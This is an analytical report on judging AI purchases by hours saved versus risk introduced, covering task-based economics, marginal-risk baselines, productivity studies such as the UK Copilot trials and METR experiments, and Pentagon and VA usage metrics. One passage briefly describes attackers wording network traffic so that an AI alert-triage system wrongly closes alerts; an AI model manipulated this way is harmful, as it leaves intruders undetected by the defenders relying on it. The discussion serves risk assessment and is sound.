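# Measuring AI by the Labor It Saves or by the Risk It Introduces

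## What labor measures and risk measures count

Organizations that buy or oversee artificial intelligence (AI) judge it in two broad ways. Labor measures count the human work a system replaces or speeds up, in hours saved or tasks completed. Risk measures estimate how much harm could result from letting the system do the work, and how likely that harm is. The two can lead to opposite conclusions. A system may save thousands of hours and still leave its owner worse off, because its mistakes cost more than the hours were worth. If a system makes fewer mistakes than people do, it may be a good purchase even though it saves no time.

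In an invented example of a labor measure, a security team receives 200,000 alerts a year, which are automatic warnings of suspicious network activity. An analyst has to decide whether to close each alert as harmless or investigate it. At 10 minutes each, the alerts take about 33,300 hours, which cost $2.0 million at $60 an hour. The team then buys an AI system for $100,000 a year that closes 180,000 alerts on its own and passes the other 20,000 to analysts. That frees 30,000 hours, worth $1.8 million, for a net saving of $1.7 million a year, or 85 percent of the original cost.

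The arithmetic is right. It would also be exactly the same if some of the 180,000 closed alerts had been real intrusions.

### The task-based model

Calculations like these have precedents in labor economics. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) treated work as a series of tasks and asked which of them a computer could perform. Their earliest example is the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from instructions on punched cards. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit rules, and nonroutine if nobody understood the rules well enough to write them down. They classed driving through city traffic and reading scrawled handwriting as nonroutine, but the boundary has moved considerably since then.

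They wrote output, Q, as

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β

where L_R is routine labor, C is computer capital, L_N is nonroutine labor, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of nonroutine work. The important symbol is the plus sign. Routine labor and computer capital simply add up, so a unit of one replaces a unit of the other, and the routine wage cannot stay above the price of the computing that would do the same job. As computing gets cheaper, firms buy more of it and people move out of routine tasks. Nonroutine work becomes more valuable, since it now has more routine output to act on. By the estimate of Autor and colleagues, the model can explain 60 percent of the shift in relative demand toward college-educated labor between 1970 and 1998.

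The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the approach further by letting firms choose how each task is done. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes their version, in which a firm compares the unit cost of labor and of capital for each task and uses the cheaper one. When AI improves or its price falls, firms assign more tasks to machines.

Given how productive a person and a machine are at a task, the choice between them depends only on their relative price. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) gives an example in which a person has productivity 100 on every task, while a machine has 200 on some tasks and does far worse on the rest. Once the wage exceeds half the machine's rental cost, the machine takes the tasks it is good at because it costs less per unit of output. People keep the other tasks as long as the wage stays below ten times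 the rental cost. If machine time is expensive enough, people can keep work even when the machine is better at everything. The paper also shows that teams of AI agents can cut costs through scale alone, without getting better at any task, so a falling cost per task is poor evidence of better work.

For the security team the comparison is lopsided. An alert costs $10 of analyst time or about 56 cents of system cost.

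The 180,000 alerts make up 90 percent of the team's costs, and each becomes 94.4 percent cheaper, so the total saving is 0.90 times 0.944, or 85 percent, as before. Economists apply the same rule to whole economies and call it Hulten's theorem, after Charles Hulten, who published it in 1978. The gain in total factor productivity (output per unit of all inputs combined) is roughly the cost share of the affected tasks times the average saving on them. This approximation works for small changes.

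### Acemoglu's forecast and its successors

The best-known use of the rule for AI is a deliberately cautious one. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a paper that first circulated in 2024, forecast the effect of AI on American productivity over ten years from four inputs:

- About 19.9 percent of tasks, weighted by wages, are open to AI.
- Firms will find it worthwhile to automate about 23 percent of those within the decade, which leaves 4.6 percent of all tasks.
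- AI cuts labor costs on these tasks by 27 percent on average, a figure from early experiments with language-model assistants.
- Labor makes up somewhat more than half of the cost of the tasks, 53.5 or 57 percent depending on the weighting.

The product is 0.66 or 0.71 percent, and the published ceiling is 0.66. These are ten-year totals, so they amount to less than a tenth of a percent a year. Acemoglu then lowered the ceiling to 0.53 percent because the early experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn. Harder tasks depend heavily on context and have no objective record of success to learn from. Alert sorting has both features to some degree.

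Acemoglu also corrected for harmful new tasks that AI creates, such as manipulating people online, which add to gross domestic product (GDP) because somebody pays for them. Using evidence on social media, he estimated that such tasks could raise measured GDP by about 2 percent while lowering welfare by about 0.72 percent. His correction applies to new tasks with a harmful purpose, but a security team faces a different problem, the harm that arises when a machine does an existing, useful task badly.

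Later estimates keep the formula and change the inputs. *AI Economics* (2026), a personal site that compares two competing forecasts, notes that both multiply task scope, feasibility, labor share and gain per task. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports experiments on consulting, data-analysis and management tasks, in which each year of progress in leading models was associated with an 8 percent reduction in task time. It then repeats the calculation with the same task scope (19.9 percent) and labor share (57 percent) but a gain per task of 175.1 percent. The resulting productivity gain is about 20 percent over ten years, some thirty times Acemoglu's upper estimate.

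Better models explain only part of that gap. The newer calculation has no feasibility step, and restoring Acemoglu's 23 percent lowers the product to about 4.6 percent. The 175 percent gain is also too large to treat as a small change. If it means that a worker produces 2.75 times as much per hour, hours per task fall by 64 percent. Using 64 percent instead of 175 gives about 7 percent without the feasibility step and 1.7 percent with it. The 23 percent is itself doubtful now, because it came from a study of what computer-vision systems cost to deploy, and AI has become much cheaper since. On these inputs, the gain is between two and eleven times Acemoglu's ceiling, but well short of 20 percent.

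*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole economic effect but leaves out the most important channels, above all research, where even a mild change could double productivity growth. This seems a fair criticism of a growth forecast, and the 2024 figure should not serve as a guide to what AI can do today. But optimists and skeptics alike are arguing about how many tasks shift from people to machines and how much cheaper those tasks become, not about whether the machines' output is as good.

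### When hours can stand for value

The model adds routine labor to computer capital, which assumes that people and computers do a task equally well. This is nearly true of weaving with a punched-card loom, but a buyer would have to establish it for judgments about suspicious logins.

The full gain from handing work to an AI system has two parts:

gain = (C_h − C_a) − (L_a − L_h)

Here C_h and C_a are the costs of doing the work with people alone and with the AI system, and L_h and L_a are the losses that errors cause in each case. A labor measure estimates the first bracket. It equals the gain only when the second bracket is zero, which requires output of equal quality and errors no costlier than before. An equal number of errors is not enough, because one expensive error can cost more than a thousand cheap ones. C_a should also include the cost of the time people spend checking the system's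 output, which buyers often leave out.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that most economic models implicitly assume that cheap machine output turns directly into value. In their own model, people's capacity to verify output is the scarce resource. When deployment exceeds that capacity, measured activity rises while a hidden debt builds up in the gap between what the metrics show and what people wanted. The paper is theoretical and does not establish how large that debt is in any real firm. The task model can also account for risk. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) assigns each task to a person or an AI agent under stated conditions of both cost and risk. The usual savings calculation, however, includes wages but omits errors.

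Statisticians have long faced a similar problem with public services, because hospitals and schools sell little at market prices that might reflect quality. Britain's Office for National Statistics therefore looks at both how many knee operations the health service performs and how the patients fare. Parker (2026), in *Measuring up*, reviews work on AI in the public sector by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and finds a large gap between the time savings that studies report and the outcomes that matter to the public. She also shows that the value of a saved hour depends on how it is used. Social workers who used AI to transcribe meetings hoped to spend the saved time on the people in their care, while some managers considered raising caseloads. The security team's $1.8 million saving likewise assumes that the team either cuts 30,000 paid hours or spends them on work worth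 $60 an hour. If it does neither, the saving is smaller.

Automation can replace many hours of paid work with little gain in efficiency, even when quality stays the same. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so" automation, and their standard example, as the World Economic Forum (2020) reports it, is the supermarket self-checkout. It lowers the store's wage bill without making the task more efficient, because customers now scan the groceries. A labor measure that counts only paid hours records the cashier's time as saved, though customers still do most of the work unpaid.

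So-so automation can also come from a small price gap. Suppose the alert system cost $9.50 per alert instead of 56 cents. Under the task model, the system would still do the work, since $9.50 is less than $10, and the team could still report 30,000 hours saved. The net saving would be $90,000. With so little saved, a very small rise in losses from errors would make the purchase a mistake.

### Risk introduced, and the baseline it needs

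*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two definitions of risk. The general standard ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes good surprises, while the safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines it by the probability and severity of harm. The safety definition is the useful one here. *CENTRY* (2026), which builds on the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, quantifies risk as the expected magnitude of harm from an AI system's behavior. A 1 percent chance of losing $10 million has the same expected value as a certain loss of $100,000, but a buyer who could survive only the smaller loss has reason to look at extreme losses as well.

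A purchasing decision needs a difference between two such quantities. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, a framework from the Australian research agency CSIRO, define marginal risk as

ΔR = R_new − R_baseline

In this report, risk introduced is the change in expected and extreme losses when AI does the work, compared with the same work done without it. A positive result means that the AI adds risk, and a negative one means that it removes some. Chen and colleagues include cost and performance in R, but this report counts the cost of doing the work under labor to avoid counting it twice.

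The baseline is how well, how fast and at what cost people do the work without the AI system. Buyers tend to skip measuring it. Chen and colleagues plausibly explain that people accept an existing process as safe because it has not yet failed badly or because nothing better was available, and rarely measure its errors. In their test case, an organization has two reviewers score each application from 1 to 5, with a third stepping in if the scores differ by more than a set amount, and it considers replacing one reviewer with a language model. Nobody knows whether the old scores were right, so nobody can say how risky the old process was, yet it is the standard the new one has to meet.

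Comparing an AI system's harms with the baseline can favor the system. Imagine a clinic where staff who read scans unaided miss signs of disease, and five patients a year come to serious harm as a result. With an AI reader, the number is three. The risk introduced is minus two harms a year, and a regulator who looked only at the three would block an improvement. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) mentions, under its French name, a principle from European transport regulation that a new system must be "globally at least as good" as the existing state of the art. That is, the risk introduced must not be above zero.

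The three harms that remain are the clinic's total risk from this work, which Williams and colleagues call absolute risk. Total risk is the right figure for deciding whether the clinic should do the work at all, how much insurance to buy, or whether three harms are too many by any standard. An overseer needs both the total and the change, because the total can be unacceptable even when the change is small or negative. The change should be in absolute units rather than percentages. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

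Baselines can also change over time. Williams and colleagues found that at least six AI developers refer, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to their competitors' models, so a competitor's weak safeguards may become a reason for a developer to relax its own. They remark that no aviation company could persuade a regulator with that argument. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes a related danger in comparing each new model with the riskiest ones already available, since every release can then look like a small step. Similarly, a team buying an alert system may approve a series of small increases in risk without noticing the total if it compares each year's system only with the previous year's. Keeping the original human baseline figures on file is a simple precaution.

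The subtraction leaves out much of the risk from AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates how much more damage attackers can do with AI than without it, in scenarios that run from phishing to espionage. A security team faces those attackers whether or not it buys an AI alert system, so their effect appears in both R_new and R_baseline and cancels out. This holds only if the team measures both under the same threat. Comparing human results against last year's attacks with the machine's results against this year's would make the machine look worse than it is. However, if intruders learn to word their traffic so that the AI system closes the alert, that counts as risk introduced, because the team would not have had that weakness without the system.

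### What makes a deployment security-critical

The gap between labor measures and risk measures matters most in security-critical deployments, meaning uses in which an error can expose systems, people or a state to serious harm. Most examples come from cyber defense, military, clinical and infrastructure work, but whether a deployment is security-critical depends on the use, not on the model or the industry. *CENTRY* states that AI risk is not an intrinsic property of a model in isolation and may change with the conditions of deployment. For example, a security team might use one language model both to draft meeting minutes and to close alerts. Someone would have to correct an error in the minutes, but a wrongly closed alert may leave an intruder inside the network and give no one a reason to look again. Attackers also benefit from such errors and will look for them.

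The team saves the same small amount on every alert, a little under $10. Wrongly closing an alert usually costs little but occasionally costs an enormous amount, and $1.7 million of extra losses in a year would cancel the whole saving. In ordinary office work, the second bracket of the equation is often small enough to ignore, so hours saved are a decent guide to value. A buyer cannot tell which case applies from the industry alone. Planning a hospital's parking is not security-critical just because a hospital does it, while booking flights may well be if the passengers are diplomats whose movements someone else wants to know.

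## How time savings are measured, and how far the figures can be trusted

Time saved is the difference between how long a piece of work took with AI and how long the same work would have taken without it. One of these times is always an estimate, because a person who has done a task once does it faster the second time. In surveys, workers estimate it from memory. In randomized trials, researchers estimate it from similar tasks that people did without AI. Analysts who use usage logs multiply each recorded use by an assumed saving, and those who use databases of job tasks have an AI model estimate the saving.

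### Surveys: the British Copilot trials

The British government's figure of 26 minutes saved a day comes from a survey. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) describes a trial in which 20,000 civil servants had Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for email, documents and meetings, in the last three months of 2024. Near the end of the trial, 7,115 of them answered a survey and picked the time band closest to their average daily saving. The analysts took the midpoint of each band, counted "more than an hour" as 60 minutes, and arrived at 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year. In a statement to the UK Parliament (2025), the government called the methodology robust.

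The lowest band on the form was "none or less than 5 minutes", so people whom Copilot had slowed down could not report it. If half the users gained 20 minutes a day and the other half lost 20, the true average would be zero, but the form would give an average of at least 10 minutes. The sample also probably overrepresented enthusiasts, since about a fifth of license holders were inactive in a typical month, but only 2 percent of respondents had not used the tool at all.

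The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which took part in the trial, added a comparison group. *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compares the answers of 1,716 users with those of 2,535 colleagues without a license, adjusting for grade, job, age and other differences. It estimates that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. That figure depends heavily on one adjustment, because the estimate was only 10 to 12 minutes until the analysts also adjusted for people's interest in AI. They reasoned that keen staff would spend longer on these tasks anyway. But they asked about that interest after people had used Copilot, and they acknowledge that using it may have changed the answers.

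The 19-minute figure is the mean of eight estimates for routine tasks, which range from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 for searching. Someone who did all eight tasks would save 155 minutes a day, yet only 30 percent of users reported saving more than an hour. Perhaps the two groups interpreted the time bands differently, or differed in ways that the adjustments missed. The comparison is decent evidence that Copilot saved some time, but it is not a reliable measure of how much.

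For the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), 300 staff kept a diary for a week and recorded 1,424 uses. For each use, they entered the time taken, their estimate of the time it would have taken without Copilot, whether they used the output, and whether they would have done the task at all without the tool. The analysts then counted as a loss any time spent on unused outputs or on tasks that staff would not otherwise have done. The average saving on editing a document fell from 1.7 hours to 0.4, and on making an image from 1.5 hours to minus 0.5. When each kind of task is weighted by how often it appeared in the diaries, these corrections remove more than half of the hours that staff reported saving.

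The corrected figure is probably too low, since an extra task may be worth something. The uncorrected figure is too high because it includes all the hours an image would have taken by hand, even if nobody would otherwise have made it.

The department also watched 11 people do set tasks, some with Copilot and some without, and had an analyst score the results from 1 to 5 without knowing who had used it.

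| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| PowerPoint slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Summarizing reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |

With two or three people in each cell, these numbers are weak evidence about Copilot, and the 2024 version is long out of date. They do show that time figures can mislead when reported alone. Judged only by time, slides look like one of Copilot's successes. The diaries had recorded a time saving on data analysis, but the observed users were slower and less accurate at it.

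### Randomized trials: METR's experiments

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and studies their effect on research work, ran the best-known trial between February and June 2025. It recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 tasks from their own projects and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random whether the developer could use AI on each task. Fortune reported that when AI was allowed, most developers chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in.

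In METR's experiment, tasks took developers 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent; METR 2026), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster. For a task that takes an hour by hand, they would have guessed 48 minutes with AI, when the real time was about 71. METR knows of no other study that compared a survey with an experiment on the same people and the same measure, so this gap of about 40 percentage points is the best available evidence of how wrong self-reports can be. The result comes from 16 people in one trade, so it doesn't justify subtracting 40 points from every survey.

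The slowdown itself was measured with the tools of early 2025. AI has improved greatly since, so the result should not be cited as a finding about current systems. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that more recent models materially speed developers up.

In August 2025 METR began a larger trial with the same design as its first, covering 57 developers, 143 code repositories and more than 800 tasks. For the 10 developers who returned from the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For the 47 new recruits, tasks took an estimated 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero. METR does not trust either figure, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30 and 50 percent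 of those surveyed said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

A trial can miss time savings if developers withhold the tasks that AI would speed up most. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take 2 hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, or by 47 percent. If the developer withholds the long task, the trial shows no effect.

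METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Some developers ran AI agents on several tasks at once and could not say how long each one took. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR concludes that its estimates probably understate the speedup, although the data are only very weak evidence of its size. A reanalysis from March 2026, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimates the speedup at 6 percent overall, 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25 percent for the developer who gained most. This fits METR's suspicion that the missing tasks were the ones AI would have sped up most, but the reanalysis could not measure tasks that developers never submitted.

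One way to measure time savings is to give everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a November pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that adapts an existing AI model. METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus group's eight-hour result, a speedup of 1.8 times. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot shows the difference between the two models but not the total time either one saves. That comparison may be more useful to a buyer choosing between two versions of a tool.

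### Usage logs and task databases

The time an AI tool saves can be estimated by multiplying the number of times people use it by the minutes saved per use. If staff drafted 10,000 emails with the tool and each draft saved 6 minutes, the total is 1,000 hours. Software can record the number of drafts exactly, but the 6 minutes is an assumption, and any error in it produces a proportional error in the total.

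A more careful method uses session transcripts. METR (2026) did this for its own staff's sessions with Claude Code, an AI coding agent, by dividing the estimated time without AI by the time with AI. It measured the time with AI by adding up the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message. Half an hour spent silently reading the agent's work therefore adds little to the measured time, which makes the saving look larger than it is.

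The estimate of the time without AI is the less reliable figure. Epoch AI, a research group that applied a similar method to engineers working on OpenAI's coding tool Codex, had language models estimate this time, and the answers were so noisy that it used the median and sorted the results into broad buckets. It also treats the implied saving as an upper bound, because engineers without AI would have built less or something different instead of writing the same code by hand. METR likewise presents its 5,305 transcripts as a way to find an upper bound on productivity gains.

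Task databases extend the method to whole economies. O*NET, a database of American occupations, breaks each job into tasks. A researcher can have a model judge which tasks AI could do and how much time it would save, then put the answers into the kind of formula that Acemoglu used. In 2025, Tamkin and McCrory combined O*NET with logs of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They estimated regular use in about 11 percent of tasks, weighted by wages, and an average time reduction of 80 percent. That reduction makes work five times as fast, so the formula gives a productivity gain of 0.11 × ln(5), or roughly 17 percent.

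METR (2026) argues that this estimate is probably too high. An O*NET task such as rewriting documents in another language covers many different jobs, from a short paragraph to a legal contract, and people bring Claude the parts it is good at. The fivefold speedup may be real for those parts, but the formula applies it to the whole category. In the extreme, Claude could greatly speed up the work in the logged conversations while barely speeding up the job as a whole.

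### The Ada Lovelace Institute's critique

In May 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute published a briefing, led by Sumedha Deshmukh, on claims about AI and productivity in the British public sector. Parker, an associate director there, makes two objections to method that apply to the studies above. Some studies ask people to estimate the time they saved but give them no way to report that a task took longer. Others have an AI model score task databases, often with no input from the people who do the jobs. She adds that studies rarely count the lifetime cost of the technology or follow up after a pilot ends, that positive findings get the headlines, and that AI companies shape much of the research on their own products.

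The Institute is concerned because so much money is at stake. Government estimates of possible savings and productivity benefits run as high as £45 billion a year. *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'* (Markson, 2026) quotes the briefing's warning that a single estimate can contribute to decisions to "spend billions". It also reports that new civil service tools that automate such estimates have increased the influence of single studies.

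The Institute recommends that researchers report ranges instead of one headline number, track error rates and service quality alongside time, check self-reports against observed work, and state how much a result depends on its setting. Both departmental evaluations of Copilot partly do this, one by using a comparison group and the other by observing tasks. The Institute's critique is about the quality of the evidence and does not show that the savings are small. Poor measurement can also hide a gain, as it probably did in METR's late-2025 trial. But the flaws the Institute lists in surveys and costing mostly push the estimates up.

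### Why speed and value differ

Even perfectly accurate timing would leave a problem, because people change how they spend their day when they get a faster tool. METR illustrates this with a software engineer who has eight hours and produces four documents and four code changes, each taking an hour. AI halves the time for a code change but doesn't speed up documents. With the same split of time, the engineer now produces four documents and eight code changes.

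The gain is 33 percent on the old workload, since eight hours of work now take six. It is 50 percent on the new workload, because the day's output would have taken twelve hours by hand and now takes eight. The gain in value should lie between the two. If value is the square root of the product of documents and code changes, it rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.7, or by 41 percent.

The measures differ more as AI gets better at some tasks and not others. In METR's second example, a code change takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI. The gain is 67 percent on the old workload, 124 percent in value and 200 percent on the new workload. A company could honestly report any of the three. Surveys and logs tend to produce the largest figure, because people think about the work they do now and logs record only that work.

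The ordering assumes that people judge correctly where AI helps and divide their time accordingly, which the developers in the early-2025 trial did not do. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that people do only because AI has made it easy. Examples from its own office include redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check.

METR tried to separate speed from value in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, while three different questions about the value of their work produced medians between 1.4 and 2 times. METR recommends the value questions because they are closer to what an employer wants to know, but they are harder to answer and still rely on self-reports. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, and its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported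 the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work from two of them, and it judged both claims overstated. Respondents also recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. Although the people and tasks differed, this is a reason to discount the memories.

Figures for Anthropic show how far apart honest measures of one workplace can be. The company reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, converts this into research output with the formula

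U = M^β

where M is the growth in code and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If that share was one half, eight times the code yields √8, or about 2.8 times the research. The result hardly changes if code is a somewhat better or worse substitute for other work. It does change if the code is padded. In METR's first trial, developers wrote more lines per task with AI, perhaps 1.8 times as many, and correcting for the same padding at Anthropic brings the gain down to about 2. Kwa settles on 2.5, while the median Anthropic employee in a March 2026 survey claimed 4.

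Overall progress also depends on computing power, so it should speed up by less than the researchers do. A METR team spent 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026 examining the pace of progress at Anthropic. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, within a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). This effect is substantial and was measured by outcomes rather than keystrokes. It is hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

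### Where the saved time goes

Even real time savings from AI may not increase output, sometimes because the next step in the process has not become faster. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analyzed 300 million work events at 718 firms, comparing firms that adopted AI coding tools earlier with those that adopted them later. Both coding assistants and the more autonomous agents made programmers more productive, but the gains did not fully carry through to software output or employment. With agents, the obstacle was code review, where reviewers took longer and sent more of the code back for revision. Suppose a feature needs ten hours of writing and ten of review. If AI halves the writing time and review grows to thirteen hours, a 50 percent saving on one task becomes a 10 percent saving on the feature.

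Elsewhere, staff spend the saved time on activities whose value nobody measures. In the Work and Pensions survey, 89 percent of the users who reported savings said they put the time into other tasks, and about 60 percent used it to improve their work or plan ahead. Some took breaks that they used to skip. Staff at Business and Trade mentioned strategic work, training sessions and a lunchtime walk. These activities may be worthwhile, but they do not appear in a department's output.

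The cross-government trial could not identify how people spent the 26 minutes they saved. At the Department for Business and Trade, colleagues without Copilot noticed no productivity improvement among those who had it, and the department found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity. But productivity was not a key aim of its evaluation, and the department collected little data on it.

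## How governments and companies use labor measures when they buy AI

Figures like the 26 minutes a day saved in the British Copilot trial are usually reused outside the original evaluation. Buyers multiply a pilot's result by the size of the workforce to make a business case for a contract. After the purchase, managers track users and hours on a dashboard, and eventually an official quotes one of its numbers in public. People tend to drop the first study's caveats along the way.

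A business case for the US military by the Mack Institute at the Wharton School extrapolates from a handful of experiments with AI. The institute matched military jobs to similar civilian ones, then applied the percentage gains from the experiments to a full working year of 2,080 hours for everyone in each job group. For one group of about 849,000 people, a gain of 25.1 percent turns 2,080 hours a year into 2,602. Across the whole force, the gains add up to about 682 million extra hours a year, or 17.2 percent.

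An experiment on a few tasks is thus taken to represent everything a soldier or clerk does in a year. One of the experiments, by Goh and colleagues, found that cases took longer on average with GPT-4, an OpenAI model. The Mack Institute attributed this to inexperience and assumed that fewer errors would speed up the work in the long run. That may prove right, but the experiment did not measure such a gain.

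*Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies. It found that vendors sometimes brought AI to agencies that had no specific requirement for it. An agency that never wrote down what it needed has no standard of accuracy to hold the vendor to, so the number of people using the product becomes the obvious thing to report.

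### GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, launched GenAI.mil in December 2025. The platform gives service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial chatbots. It started with Google's Gemini and had added ChatGPT and Grok by the end of August 2026.

In the strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told leaders to "measure and manage cycle time and adoption rates as decisive variables". He ordered the Pentagon's AI office to set metrics for usage and "mission impact", and wrote that future funding decisions would depend mainly on those metrics. He also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend.

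Officials have since reported several usage figures for GenAI.mil. More than one million people had used the platform within two months of its launch, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. An official put the number at 1.2 million in an April talk covered by DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026), and the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO (2026), put it at over 1.6 million in late June. In September, James Mazol, a senior research official, said that 1.7 million people had used the platform and that about half a million of them used generative AI nearly every day, according to Harper's *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (2026).

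Some sources have also presented the running total as a daily figure. In June the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, spoke of 1.5 million people "using AI every day", according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). Google Public Sector's *Defense leaders scale agents for mission advantage*, a sponsored page from a supplier to the platform, advertises "1.7 million daily users". Both numbers are at least three times Mazol's estimate of near-daily use.

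The number of prompts, the requests that people type into a chatbot, makes the figure of 1.5 million daily users hard to believe. *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (CDO Magazine, 2026) reports that 1.3 million users had sent just over 57 million prompts by late May. That is about 44 each in five and a half months, or two a week. The platform averaged some 350,000 prompts a day, so no more than about 350,000 people can have sent one on an average day. Usage was growing, but it would have had to jump enormously in three weeks to reach 1.5 million people a day.

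The growth rate depends on the starting point. Michael put the number of AI users in December at 80,000. An increase from 80,000 to 1.5 million gives the 1,775 percent in the headline of Rogelberg (2026), *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use*. Mazol dated the same 80,000 to the start of the second Trump administration, almost a year earlier. The Special Operations Association of America (SOAA) reports in *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier* that about 700,000 people had used NIPRGPT, an earlier military chatbot. The increase from 700,000 to 1.5 million is 114 percent.

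The officials also used different workforce sizes. Michael cited 1.5 million users out of 3.5 million staff, or 43 percent, and Mazol cited 1.7 million out of 3 million, or 57 percent. More than half of that apparent rise comes from the smaller workforce figure. Two days after Mazol spoke, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported more users in a single week than Mazol had cited for the platform's entire history. Mazol's number may have been out of date, or the officials may have counted different things.

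Claims about time saved are much less well supported. Michael's example was an annual report to Congress that "would otherwise take 200 hours of staffing time" and that AI could draft in five. Michael did not say whether the five hours include checking the draft. CDAO claimed that staff were "cutting many tasks from months to days" but gave no measurements.

Rogelberg cites a count of about 1,400 reports that Congress required from the department in 2020. If the 200-hour example is accurate and typical, saving 195 hours on each would free 273,000 hours a year, the work of about 131 full-time staff. That would be worthwhile but tiny in a workforce of 3 million, and it is weak evidence of what the other users gain.

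Jacob Glassman, another research official, told DefenseScoop that there won't necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for all the efficiency gains. He compared the task to measuring what offices gained when they replaced typewriters with computers. He also recalled a short-staffed team that used GenAI.mil for a report to Congress and called the result its best in five years. This is at least a judgment of quality, but the team was judging its own report.

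*The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) noted in June that the Pentagon had disclosed no error rates, accuracy metrics or quality assessments for the platform. Hegseth had asked for metrics of both usage and mission impact. Officials may have mission impact metrics internally, but the public has seen almost only usage metrics.

### The Veterans Affairs chat tools

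The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) counted the users of its AI chat tools but not the tools' errors. Its hospital system, the Veterans Health Administration, lets staff enter patient information into two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. In October 2025 the VA's Office of Inspector General, its internal watchdog, began to examine how clinicians used them.

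The VA Office of Inspector General was concerned enough to publish a warning before finishing its review. In a January memorandum, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it reported that the Veterans Health Administration had no formal way to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI. Two small teams ran the generative AI work through an informal collaboration and had not coordinated with the VA's National Center for Patient Safety when they introduced the tools for clinical use.

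VA OIG published its full findings in June, in *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). The VA was also piloting a purpose-built tool, Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to a medical visit and drafts the note for the patient's record. It had classified the scribe as "high-impact", a federal category for AI that could seriously affect people's rights or safety. The VA therefore had to test the scribe before deployment, assess its impact, train its users, monitor it, keep people in charge of its output, offer a remedy to anyone it affected and collect feedback.

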